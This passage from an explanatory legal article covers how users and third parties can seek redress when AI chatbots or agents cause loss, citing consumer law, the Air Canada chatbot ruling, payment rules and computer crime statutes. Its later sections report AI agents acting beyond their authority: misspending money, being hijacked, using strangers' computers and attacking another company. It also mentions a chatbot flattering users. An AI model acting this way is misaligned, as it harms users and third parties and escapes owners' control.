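Consumer law is more useful to users. If a travel company hides the commissions that influence its assistant's recommendations, EU law on unfair commercial practices can entitle the user to damages, a lower price or an end to the contract. The user has to show that the practice was misleading and caused a loss.

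A user's claim is stronger when they can show what the chatbot said and exactly how much they lost. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt had a screenshot and an exact loss of C$650.88. A user whom a chatbot has flattered for months has no such screenshot or exact loss, and would struggle to prove which decision the flattery changed.

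A new EU directive on defective products, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, will make it easier for some users to prove their claims. It covers software, and a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It also prevents companies from excluding this liability in their contracts. But users can claim only for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or personal data, not for purely financial losses such as the extra cost of an expensive hotel.

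### A user whose agent misspends money

The owner of an AI assistant will probably learn of a bad purchase from the bank, since no general rule requires the AI company to report it. US law limits a cardholder's losses from unauthorised payments, often to $50, but a payment by someone the cardholder gave the card to may count as authorised until the cardholder tells the bank otherwise. Legislators wrote this rule with people in mind, and it is unclear how courts will apply it to software. An owner has a better argument that a payment was unauthorised if a stranger hijacked the assistant than if the assistant bought the same ticket five times on its own.

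The airline may refuse a refund too. Under a law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

That leaves the AI company, whose terms may limit the claim. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. A user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $5,000 loss. The terms also required most US users to go to private arbitration and barred class actions. EU courts can strike out unfair consumer terms, but the user still has to prove what the agent did and that it broke an instruction or a promise. A signed receipt for each booking would make this much easier to prove.

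The owner can also be the defendant. Section 1714.46 applies to anyone who "used" the AI, so if a hijacked assistant harms the owner's friend, the owner can't use the defense that the assistant acted alone. The owner can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### A stranger whose account an agent uses

Data breach laws put the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that held the data. In California, a business has 30 days from discovering a breach to tell the residents affected. EU organisations generally have 72 hours to tell the authorities, and must inform individuals without undue delay if the risk to them is high. These duties help little if the hacked company doesn't know about the breach, and neither of the first two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The laws also concern personal data, so they may not cover someone whose rented computer an agent used only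 as a base.

A third party can try to sue the developer. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer or data claim compensation for damage or loss. The federal computer crime law requires intentional access, and most private claims under it need at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Knowledge may be the hardest thing to prove, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. Section 1714.46 bars the defense that the AI acted alone, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the company acted knowingly. LASST says OpenAI knew its agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The June alert supports that claim. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know all the facts, and knowing that agents had misused a package service doesn't prove that OpenAI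 knew they would attack another company.

A negligence claim requires only carelessness, and OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings would help prove it. But American courts often refuse compensation when someone causes a stranger purely financial loss, so a person who spent a weekend replacing stolen keys might recover nothing.

A stranger harmed by an AI agent has usually signed no contract with the developer, so the developer's liability cap and arbitration clause shouldn't apply. The developer might argue otherwise if the stranger also uses its chatbot. If the agent ran on a downloaded model, the stranger first has to find out who was running the agent.
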